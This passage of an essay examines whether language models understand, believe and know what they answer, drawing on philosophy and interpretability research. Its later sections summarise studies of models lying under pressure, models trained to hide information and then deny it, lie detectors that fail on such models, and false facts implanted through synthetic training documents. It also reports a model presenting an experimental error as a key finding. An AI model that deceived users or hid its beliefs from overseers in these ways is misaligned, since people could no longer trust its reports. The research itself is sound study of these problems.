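| The filter needs servicing again. What should the town do? | can't say | wait for dry weather, or move the cattle first |
| Another town has a reservoir below a pasture and no filter. Is it at risk? | can't say | yes, especially after heavy rain |

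A clever person could work out the last four answers from the list, but she would have to connect the facts herself. A longer list could supply more of the answers. If it included the fact that the filter normally removes the parasite, anyone who had memorised it could answer the third question. But each new question might need another entry, and there is no limit to the questions someone could ask. For example, the resident might ask what would have happened if the rain had come on 8 May, when the filter was working again.

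Most of these questions test abilities that Alison Hills includes in her account of understanding why. On her view, someone who understands why people fell ill can, in the right circumstances, do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- infer from the cause that people would fall ill;
- draw the matching inference in a similar case;
- give the right cause when told that people are ill;
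- give the right cause in a similar case.

The question about the other town calls for the fourth of these abilities. To fit an answer to the listener, the officer has to explain in her own words. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations*, says that explanations fit new information into what people already believe, so the officer has to start from what the resident believes. She might tell an engineer which part of the filter failed and tell a parent which taps to avoid. Sometimes a comparison helps people understand more than a fact does. Chen and colleagues suggest that people understand the size of the Sun much better when they see a bowling ball beside a peppercorn than when they hear that it is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. Choosing such a comparison takes knowledge of both the listener and the subject. Understanding the subject lets a speaker change the wording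 and the order without misstating what caused what.

The officer also needs to notice when something is wrong, which Hills doesn't list. Suppose a doctor reports a patient who has the parasite, lives in the west and hasn't been to the east for months. This is consistent with the eight facts, since one of them is only that *nearly* all the patients live in the east. Someone who has memorised the facts will just add the report as a ninth, but someone who thinks the illness came from the reservoir will be puzzled by it and ask whether the patient works with cattle or whether the two water supplies are really separate.

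### Compression and shared patterns

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld 2019) argues that a person understands something when she has a compact representation of it and can generate whatever information she needs from it. This explains how the officer can answer questions she has never considered. It also explains a second kind of omission. She didn't tell the resident that nearly all the patients live in the east, because he can work that out from where the water goes.

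Compression alone doesn't amount to understanding *why*, though. There are 97 leap years in every 400 years. Someone could memorise them all, or learn that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by four, except for century years that aren't divisible by 400. The rule is far shorter than the list and covers years not on it. Yet a person can apply it perfectly with no idea why the calendar has leap years. Wilkenfeld could reply that this person has compressed the calendar, and so understands which years are leap years but not why. Someone who knows that the Earth takes about 365.2422 days to go round the Sun can see what the rule is for.

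Philip Kitcher's theory of unification, from the 1980s, concerns compression on a larger scale, and held that science increases understanding by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. The outbreak fits a pattern in which something harmful enters a shared supply, gets past whatever should have stopped it, and makes the people who use that supply ill after a delay. Much the same pattern covers the cholera that spread from a water pump in Broad Street, London, in 1854, and the Milwaukee outbreak of 1993, when *Cryptosporidium* got through a filtration plant and about 400,000 people fell ill. An officer who knows the pattern knows, before she has any of the facts, to look for such things as what the patients have in common and what should have protected them.

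But a pattern of argument can also run from effect to cause. The officer could infer from the illnesses that the filter had failed, but it would be absurd to tell the resident that the filter failed because people were ill. Kitcher replied that such patterns cover fewer cases and so unify less, though many philosophers doubt that this is always true. Woodward's test deals with the problem more directly, since repairing the filter would have prevented the illnesses but curing the patients would not have fixed the filter. Kitcher's account is therefore more useful for finding the relevant facts than for putting them in order.

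### Experts, writers and zips

Studies suggest that experts organise their subject differently from beginners. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates tended to group problems that involved the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes, while the doctoral students tended to group problems that could be solved with the same principle, such as the conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and the other a slope.

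So the experts had already done part of composing an answer by picking out what mattered in each problem. The study included only 16 people, so it provides little evidence about how widely experts differ. Sorting problems is also a different skill from explaining them, and an expert who sorts well may still be a poor teacher.

*The Psychology of Written Composition* (Bereiter and Scardamalia, 1987) distinguishes two ways of writing. In knowledge telling, the writer uses the topic as a cue, writes down what it brings to mind, checks that it is on the subject, and then uses the sentence she has just written as the next cue. The result can seem quite coherent, because it stays on topic and each sentence follows on from the last. In knowledge transforming, the writer moves back and forth between what she thinks and how to put it to the reader, and a difficulty with one can lead her to change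 the other. The officer, for example, might look for a word to connect the broken filter to the illness and realise that she has never checked whether the filter removes this parasite.

One piece of evidence for the distinction comes from planning. When researchers asked ten-year-olds to make notes before writing, the notes were often very close to the finished text, whereas adults' notes contained ideas and aims that they later rearranged. This shows that the children planned less, but it doesn't show that they had a weaker understanding of the subject. A child who understands football well may still write about it by putting down one thing after another.

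People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things until they try to explain them. In the first of a series of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Their ratings fell after they wrote out step by step how some of the devices worked, and fell further after they answered a question that tested their understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards.

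In later experiments, people's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less when they had to name the capitals of countries, and hardly at all when they described a procedure or the plot of a film. It is therefore unlikely that examining any kind of knowledge closely lowers ratings to the same degree. People who use a zip every day know many facts about it but not how its parts work together. A fluent short answer may therefore be weak evidence, even to the speaker, that she understands.

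Trying to explain something can also produce new understanding. In 1994 Chi and three colleagues had 13- and 14-year-olds read a text about how blood circulates. Fourteen of them explained each sentence to themselves as they read, and ten read the text twice. From the first test to the second, the explainers' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the others' by 22. The groups were small, but the result fits Bereiter and Scardamalia's account. The officer doesn't need to understand the outbreak fully before she starts to answer, because she may come to understand it while working out what to say.

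### Coherence from somewhere else

None of this shows that a coherent answer requires understanding in the person who gives it. A teacher who reads out a textbook without understanding it can still give a coherent answer, because whoever wrote the book has already chosen the facts and put them in order.

A template can also make an answer coherent. Suppose the health department gives its officers a form with spaces for the source of an outbreak, how it reached people, what should have stopped it, and who is affected. A new clerk could copy the right facts into the right spaces and read out a good causal account. The form's designer understood outbreaks in general, and somebody must have known which facts belonged in which space, but that could have been someone other than the clerk.

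In June 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* published a report of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Santa Barbara, written by Quakebot, a program that fills in a template with official data. The earthquake had happened in 1925. Someone had corrected its location in the records, which triggered a new alert with the date wrongly given as 2025. The report was coherent, though it described an earthquake eight years in the future. Readers could see the mistake, but the program didn't check the earthquake's date against the current date.

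However, borrowing a structure isn't a sign that someone lacks understanding. Most people learn much of what they understand from others, and the officer presumably learned the pattern of waterborne outbreaks from a lecturer or a book. Unlike the clerk, she can adapt the pattern to a different case. If an outbreak began in a ventilation system, she could drop the reservoir and the filter and ask what the patients had been breathing.

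Sometimes the person asking provides the organisation. A resident who says "Tell me where it came from, how it got into the water and why nothing stopped it" has already given the officer much of the answer's structure. Chen and colleagues raise a similar issue about AI systems. When a person gives a chatbot step-by-step guidance, it can be better to ask whether the two *together* understand the problem than whether the chatbot does. A chatbot's well-ordered answer to a question like the resident's is weaker evidence that the chatbot understands than the same answer to "Why are people ill?"

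### Planning in language models

Language models generate replies piece by piece, which resembles knowledge telling, so one might expect them not to plan where a sentence is going. Researchers can check whether they do by examining the network's internal activity.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When they gave it a first line that ended "grab it", the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, they found internal activity that represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they put in activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". They tried similar substitutions in 25 poems, and the line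 ended with the chosen word about 70 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence of planning, because changing the planned word changed the words before it, so the pattern didn't merely correlate with the rhyme. But the model planned only the last word of one line, "rabbit", which is far less than deciding that the rain should come before the filter.

Zhichen Dong and colleagues studied whole replies in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025). They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on the activity present before a model had written anything. The probes could predict features of the coming reply, including its length and number of reasoning steps. This suggests that models have some of a reply's overall shape in place from the start. It is weaker evidence than the rhymes, since a probe can find information that the model never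 uses. Hard questions also tend to get longer replies, so the probes may have partly detected the difficulty of the question.

Models don't all plan in the same way. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), gave the rhyming task to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised. It planned on some short programming tasks but not others, even when the tasks were similar. All of these studies concern what happens inside the network, but newer models often write notes or a draft before they reply. A model that can't hold a long plan internally could still write one down and follow it, as adult writers do.

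### Picking out the key findings

A more direct test of whether models can organise an answer is to give them real work without telling them what matters. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, did this with its own work in the autumn of 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help, so it had to organise the work itself as it went along.

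In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgment.

Two of the failures correspond closely to steps in composing an answer. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. Asking Woodward's question would have exposed the mistake, because many of those runs would presumably have produced an answer with a higher limit. Human researchers make this kind of error too, so one case doesn't show that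 the model couldn't have asked the question.

The other failure was including too much. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from when it was asked to design a graphic, but it crammed so much information into a chart that the chart no longer communicated effectively. Epoch's designer produced a clean and simple one. Fable 5.1 could usually make a basic chart on the first try, so Epoch had dropped that task from the tests.

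In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models and again found that none of the six met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it harder for them to improve a draft by rereading it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, yet Fable averaged 82 per cent on this work and Astra 65. A benchmark question usually specifies what to work out, but much of Epoch's work doesn't. The 17-point gap covers every kind of task, though, so it doesn't measure how well the two models choose what to report.

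A model can also miss a key finding without misunderstanding the results. Which findings are key depends partly on what Epoch's readers already know and care about, so an outside expert in her first week might also choose badly. The experiment with the low limit is better evidence of a failure to understand, because the model was wrong about why the runs had failed, and that error doesn't depend on who reads the report.

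### Telling the two apart

One could test whether an answerer has organised the facts herself or copied someone else's organisation by changing a fact and seeing what else changes in her answer. The outbreak should be invented, so that there is no published account to copy. The answerer would get the eight facts in jumbled order, along with some irrelevant ones, and would be asked only "Why are people ill?", with no hint of an outline.

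The questioner would then say the filter had been working all along. Someone who understood the first answer would see that it no longer holds together. She would say the filter should have removed the parasite, and ask whether untreated water had entered the pipes further down. She would have no reason to change what she said about the rain or the date of the first illness. The clerk with the form would probably write "filter working" in the space for what should have stopped the outbreak and leave the rest as it was. The questioner could also ask for a one-sentence answer, since someone who can't tell which facts matter will have trouble choosing what to cut.

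A single success could be luck, so the test should include outbreaks spread through food and air as well as water. Some answerers could have the form and others not. If only those with the form did well, the organisation of their answers probably came from the form.

With a language model, researchers could go further by altering its internal representation of whether the filter was working, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". The parts of the answer that depend on the filter should then change, while the account of the rain should stay the same. How much such a result would prove depends on what understanding is. If it is an ability, as Hills thinks, then giving the right answers after every change is a large part of understanding the outbreak. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the view that understanding consists in what is inside a system. On that view, the same answers are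 only evidence of understanding.

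## Whether machines believe what they answer

Philosophers disagree about belief in much the same way. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) calls theories "deep" if they treat beliefs as internal states and "shallow" if they treat them as dispositions.

### What each theory asks of a machine

Shallow theories are easier for a machine to satisfy, because they set no conditions on what is inside it. Frankish uses Daniel Dennett's version, which holds that something has beliefs if people can reliably predict much of its behaviour by assuming that it has sensible beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them, and if no other practical method predicts it as well. Someone playing against a chess computer has to think this way, for instance by asking whether it wants to capture a bishop.

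Frankish tested ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married. It named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then said that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted these replies without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. By this standard, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs. In another trial, however, it said that Balzac married in Paris.

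A deep theory also requires an internal state that represents the claim and guides what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that language models represent the world. They think it is still an open question whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs also require. (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly, from chatbots' ability to answer questions, that they have beliefs.)

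### Reading a board from a network's activity

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or any description of the board. The network still learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

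Li's team used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board:

1. They fed it a list of moves and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers.
2. They worked out which squares were black, white or empty after those moves.
3. They trained probes to predict the state of each square from the recorded activity alone, without seeing the moves.
4. They compared the probes' predictions with the real board.

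The probes' error rate was only 1.7 per cent, but this doesn't prove that the network itself represented the board. Its activity might have preserved just the list of moves, and the probes might have learned to work out the board from that. So the team altered the activity to correspond to a different board, for example one with a white disc in place of a black one. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the network was using the representation the probes had found.

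### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet each of them.

- **Information.** Internal states must carry information about the world, as the Othello network's activity does about the board.
- **Causal effect.** Those states must influence what the system does. Altering the network's activity changed its moves.
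- **Patterns of reasoning.** The system must use its representations roughly as people reason. One network learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap round, as hours do on a clock. It began by memorising examples but later found a general method that also worked on new sums.
- **Matching structure.** Relations between the representations must mirror relations between the things they represent. After seeing examples labelled only with northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could correctly label positions to the south and west.
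- **Selection.** The representations must come from a process that favoured them for what they do, as natural selection favours useful traits. Training adjusts a network in whatever direction reduces its errors. Unlike mutations, these adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that matters.

This is a strong case against the claim that language models only shuffle words. But the evidence comes from several systems, some of them small networks trained on a single task, so it doesn't show that any one chatbot meets all five conditions for a claim such as "faulty wiring burned the house down". Some results also weaken the case. For example, the Othello network may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules, and models that have learned that A is B often fail to work out that B is A.

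Representing something isn't the same as believing it, either. A neighbour who wonders whether lightning caused the fire represents that possibility without believing it.

### Goals and instability

Many theories hold that beliefs and desires depend on each other. Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this view, a machine with no goals would have no beliefs, however much it represented.

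The best evidence that AI systems have goals comes from agents that write software. They break a task into steps, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of competing tendencies rather than unified goals. The point about users seems weak, since employees also work towards goals that other people set and still have beliefs about their work.

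Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as the most serious threat. A small change in a question's wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its replies as serving any one goal. They suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each session creates a separate agent, so that one writing poetry on Monday and another playing chess on Tuesday have different beliefs and desires. Or perhaps all the replies serve one goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model doesn't always say what it believes. The second answer could explain away any inconsistency unless researchers have an independent way to find out what a model believes.

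### Four tests for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for an internal state by which a model distinguishes claims it treats as true from claims it treats as false. Some critics say models can't have such a state because they only learn to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system works. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they ended up tracking the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce.

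They give four tests, which a state can pass to a greater or lesser degree.

| Test | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly matches the truth on settled questions that the model should get right | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording makes no difference | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
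| Uniformity | The same state marks truth in every subject | It works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing replies | Reversing the mark on "umbrellas keep people dry" doesn't affect the model's advice for a rainy day |

Early truth detectors failed some of these tests. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, and the probes did very well on statements like their training examples, none of which contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences.

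Collin Burns and colleagues instead looked for coherence, which researchers can do without knowing which statements are true. Their method also failed when the wording changed. Coherence is too weak a test by itself, because a state that marked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. On uniformity, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal marks of truth seemed to differ between statements with and without a negation, even when the statements were all about cities.

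Probing a model for beliefs is harder than probing it for the state of an Othello board, because a probe trained on true and false statements might detect what is true, or what is widely accepted, rather than what the model believes. The difference is clearest when the model is mistaken, so it helps to study models whose mistakes researchers have created on purpose.

### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in language models, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers either stated the fact in the model's instructions, trained the model on about 40,000 artificial documents (such as news articles and textbooks) that treated the fact as true, or edited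 the network directly, which worked poorly.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350). Models trained on documents about such facts repeated them, and generally also gave answers that fitted them when asked for things like a program for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery or an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. These models mostly kept to the false facts when the researchers told them that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. They also kept to them through four rounds of argument with another model. Models that had the facts only in their instructions used them widely too, but often gave them up when challenged in these ways. This contrast resembles the difference between believing a claim and going along with it.

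The most absurd claims took hold less firmly. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. A dispositionalist could say that it half believed the law, much as Stella, the creationist teacher, acts in some ways like someone who believes in evolution.

Ordinary truth probes generally classed the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to pick out implanted falsehoods. These probes caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Even when a probe caught a falsehood, the model may still have believed it, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

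Resisting arguments isn't clearly a sign of belief, especially when the arguments are good, as they were here. Grace Helton argues that a belief must be something its holder could change in response to strong evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein address the objection that networks can't have beliefs because their parameters stay fixed after training. They reply that models do respond to new information within a conversation. A fairer test would present a model with both good and bad reasons to give up a claim and check whether it responded only to the good ones.

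### Saying one thing under pressure and another when asked plainly

Truthfulness tests usually compare a model's answers with the facts, so they can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare a model's answers with each other. They ask the model the same neutral question three times, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020. For yes-or-no matters, they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement, and count the model as lying if its statement contradicts that belief.

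The researchers tested 30 leading models of the time on 1,500 cases. Among the ten models whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27 per cent of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63 per cent. None of the ten was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether it had lied, its replies matched their verdict 83.6 per cent of the time.

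These results show that a model can give a false answer to a question it consistently answers correctly in other settings. Ren and colleagues define belief as the consistent answer given without pressure, so the results don't show that this answer is what the model really believes. A neutral question is still a prompt, and a sceptic can ask why the reply to it should have special status. Some of the "lies" may also be more like ghostwriting, where someone drafts false claims for a client. Such writing can be wrong without reporting what the writer thinks.

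In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving at the UK AI Security Institute studied models they had trained to hide something. One model treated every user as a woman. It used the feminine form *allée* when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. People attribute hidden beliefs to each other on similar evidence, when someone's behaviour reveals what they deny.

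The team then tried four lie detectors. Three used the network's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to possible replies. On ordinary models instructed to lie, these three had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to lie. The fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the team had chosen models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

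Cooney and colleagues point out that testing lie detectors is circular. Researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say, but establishing that a model does so is itself a kind of lie detection. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might be saying it by reflex, without any belief. They found little evidence of hidden beliefs in most of the models earlier researchers had built for this purpose, and concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

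### Rewordings and related claims

Someone who believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv will normally say so however the question is worded, but models are less consistent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on carefully checked rewordings of them. The models often answered the original correctly and a rewording wrongly, or the reverse, even though the researchers had removed the randomness that normally varies their replies.

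The paper's explanation is that models are often able to answer but fail to retrieve what they need. That would make them like Kate, the examinee whose mind goes blank, and a deep theorist could say that they believe the answer all along. A dispositionalist would be more likely to say that the model only partly believes it. The factual questions are better evidence here, since a wrong answer in mathematics may just be an error in the working.

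Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask how well a belief holds up alongside the model's other views. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly. If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as a fraction:

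stability of P = (number of other claims *x* for which Pr(P given *x*) stays above the belief threshold) ÷ (number of other claims *x*)

The other claims are those the model doesn't reject. If there are 200 of them and P stays above the threshold for 176, its stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate these probabilities in 12 models. Stability was typically about 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for medical facts. Among beliefs that a model held about equally strongly, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenges in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The probabilities also nearly obeyed the rules of probability, as Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence test requires.

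This is some of the best evidence that probes detect something belief-like, because measurements inside the network predicted how the model would behave in conversation. It doesn't fully meet the test of use, since the researchers didn't alter the internal states to see whether the replies changed.

### Moves in a conversation game

Frankish grants that chatbots have beliefs but denies that they assert anything. People inform and warn each other because they have needs that depend on cooperation. A chatbot has no needs, so he sees no reason to think it wants to inform or warn anyone. He attributes to it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must give replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it believed this answer was true and relevant, and therefore a good move in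 the game.

If Frankish is right, the knowledge norm doesn't apply to chatbots, just as Williamson thinks it doesn't apply to a quiz contestant's guess. But the chat game has its own rule that replies must be true or well supported, so a chatbot that blamed the wiring without evidence would still be playing badly.

He also considers whether a chatbot's beliefs are about sentences, so that it believes only that "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to say, not that Balzac married there. He suspects that the two descriptions predict the same replies. If so, a shallow theory gives no reason to choose between them. People can have similar attitudes. Someone on a quiz show might confidently say that quarks have half-integer spin, with only a very vague idea of what that means.

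Frankish's claim that chatbots have just one desire, to play the chat game, looks weaker now that they do more than chat. He attributes more desires to people because their words fit with everything else they do. If an AI agent reports an error in a file and then repairs it, a desire to play the chat game predicts the report but not the repair. Frankish could widen the game to include carrying out tasks, but a desire to do what users ask is already close to a desire to help them.

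### Beliefs that belong to a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best seen as playing a character. They imagine a game in which the chatbot thinks of an object and the user tries to guess it by asking questions. If the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits its earlier answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits them just as well. It never had a particular object in mind, although the character it was playing claimed to. (A newer model that writes private notes could settle on an object and stick to it.)

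On this view, any belief belongs to the character the model is playing, just as it is Hamlet, not the actor, who believes that Claudius murdered the king. This explains much of the instability, because changing the wording can make the model play a different character. It also complicates research on lying. Cooney and colleagues accept that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case it isn't lying.

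But some information seems to remain when the character changes. Slocum and colleagues' models often dropped a false fact that came only from their instructions, which suggests that they still had what they had learned in training. A model playing a fraud who lies about a medicine also needs information about what the medicine really does, or it might tell the truth by accident. A defender of the character view could compare this shared information to a reference book that every character consults. The question of whether having such information is enough for belief also arises about thin belief in people.

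### Evidence that would settle the question

Suppose researchers train a chatbot on documents about an invented house fire that started in the wiring. The evidence that it believed this would be very strong if it did all of the following:

- It named the wiring however people worded the question, and in other languages too.
- It used the fact without prompting, for instance by advising the owner to have the remaining cables checked.
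- It acted on the fact in pursuit of different goals, such as making the house safe or building a model of how the fire spread.
- It stuck to its answer when the neighbour merely expressed doubt, but gave it up if a laboratory found the cable intact.
- It avoided mentioning the wiring when it played someone trying to hide the cause.

Researchers would also need to find an internal state that marked the claim as true, using a probe trained on other subjects and on sentences with negations. Reversing that state should change all these responses but not the chatbot's answers about Balzac.

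If the chatbot passed on both counts, deep and shallow theorists would have little left to disagree about. The table shows how they would probably judge other results.

| Result | Deep theory | Shallow theory |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour fits, but no stable internal state guides it | no belief | belief |
| An internal state marks the claim as true, but the behaviour varies with wording or character | disputed | partial belief at most |
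| Neither fits | no belief | no belief |

Plausible facts that models learn from many documents come closest to meeting both criteria. Models apply these facts to new tasks and defend them, and even probes designed to expose them can fail to do so. For many other claims, the evidence is closer to the table's middle row, where a deep theorist has to decide how steadily a state must guide behaviour to count as a belief.

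## Whether machines know what they answer

A chatbot that believed faulty wiring had burned the house down might still not know it, because knowledge also requires truth and good grounds. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that chatbots have knowledge before arguing that they have beliefs, though the reverse order might seem more natural. They observe that chatbots answer questions, infer that chatbots know things, and conclude from this that they have beliefs.

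### From answering to knowing

Three steps of their argument bear on knowledge:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. If you ask it for the capital of France, it tells you that it's Paris.
2. If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it knows things about that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.

They argue in similar steps from answering to acting, and from there to intentions, goals and reasoning, and conclude that the chatbot has a mind much like a person's.

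Cappelen and Dever offer the steps as good evidence, not as definitions. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Similarly, philosophers can imagine a machine that talks like a person but has no mind, which shows only that the evidence could mislead. A sceptic has to name something that chatbots lack and show that knowledge requires it.

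Radford would reject the third step, since he thought that the examinee Jean knew his dates without believing them. That wouldn't help someone who doubts that chatbots know things, because a chatbot could then also know without believing. The second step is more doubtful. A pocket calculator reliably and correctly answers a great variety of arithmetic questions, if pressing its keys counts as asking, and few people would say it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand questions and so doesn't really answer them, but the argument would then depend mostly on the first step.

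### Denying that chatbots answer

Some philosophers reject the first step. Hattangadi and Schoubye think that a chatbot's output means nothing, so it can't be an answer in the sense that Cappelen and Dever need. Cappelen and Dever respond that people are very good at telling things with minds from things without them, and they put the success rate well above 99 per cent. Hardly anyone mistakes a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned phrases, fooled people only briefly. A vice-president who thought he was typing to a colleague called the exchange ridiculous after four of ELIZA's sentences. People have talked with modern chatbots for far longer, and many still judge that the chatbots are answering them.

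This record comes from a time when almost nothing without a mind could hold a conversation. Language models are trained on human writing, so they would produce fluent replies whether or not they had minds, and people's past success may not carry over to them. Cappelen and Dever consider a related worry, that people are good at recognising other people rather than minds in general. They answer that readers happily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with strange bodies. But many of those creatures talk, so the reply doesn't show that people can tell a mind from fluent talk produced without one.

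A machine's accuracy is harder to dismiss as evidence of knowledge than its fluency, because a system that had learned only to sound like a person could name any city as the capital of France.

### Granting the answer but not the knowledge

Other sceptics accept that chatbots answer questions but deny that anything follows about what they know. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain. He agrees that "Madrid" answered his question but denies that Claude knows the answer. Cappelen and Dever object that examiners find out what students know from their answers, and that without some such inference nobody could find out what anyone knows. If Adam accepts the inference for people but not for machines, they argue, he needs a reason for the difference. They add that if Claude doesn't know the capital, its correct answer looks like a fluke, so Adam has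 no reason to ask it for the capital of Portugal.

The last point is hasty. Adam can say that Claude answers correctly because the statement that Madrid is the capital of Spain appears many times in its training text. The answer is then no more a fluke than the figures in a tide table, and he has good reason to expect the right answer about Portugal too.

He can also give a reason for treating machines differently. An examiner can infer a lot from a few correct answers because she knows what students are like. A student who can explain a hard theorem can nearly always count the letters in a word. Language models have often failed at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones, so a correct answer from a model is weaker evidence about its other answers. Cappelen and Dever warn against taking odd mistakes as a sign that there is no mind, since children make things up and nobody doubts that they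 have minds. That is a fair point about minds, but their second step requires *reliable* answers on a topic, so mistakes on a topic do count against knowledge of it.

### Knowledge as an ability

A compromise is to grant chatbots a lesser kind of knowledge, which some philosophers and cognitive scientists call instrumental knowledge. They define it by what a system can do, such as answer questions or summarise a report. They contrast it with worldly knowledge, which people have because they have structured mental models of what exists in the world and how one thing affects another.

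Instrumental knowledge can be defined along the lines of the traditional analysis. The chatbot has an instrumental belief that wiring caused the fire if it has a state that functions as a belief in producing its answers. The belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. If the belief is also true, the chatbot has instrumental knowledge.

The contrast between worldly and instrumental knowledge is sharp only if language models have no models of the world. The Othello network is evidence that some do, since it kept track of the board and could hardly have done its task well otherwise. Other tasks do not require such a model. To give someone's date of birth, a system needs little more than the date. A single language model may therefore have something like worldly knowledge about one subject and only instrumental knowledge about another.

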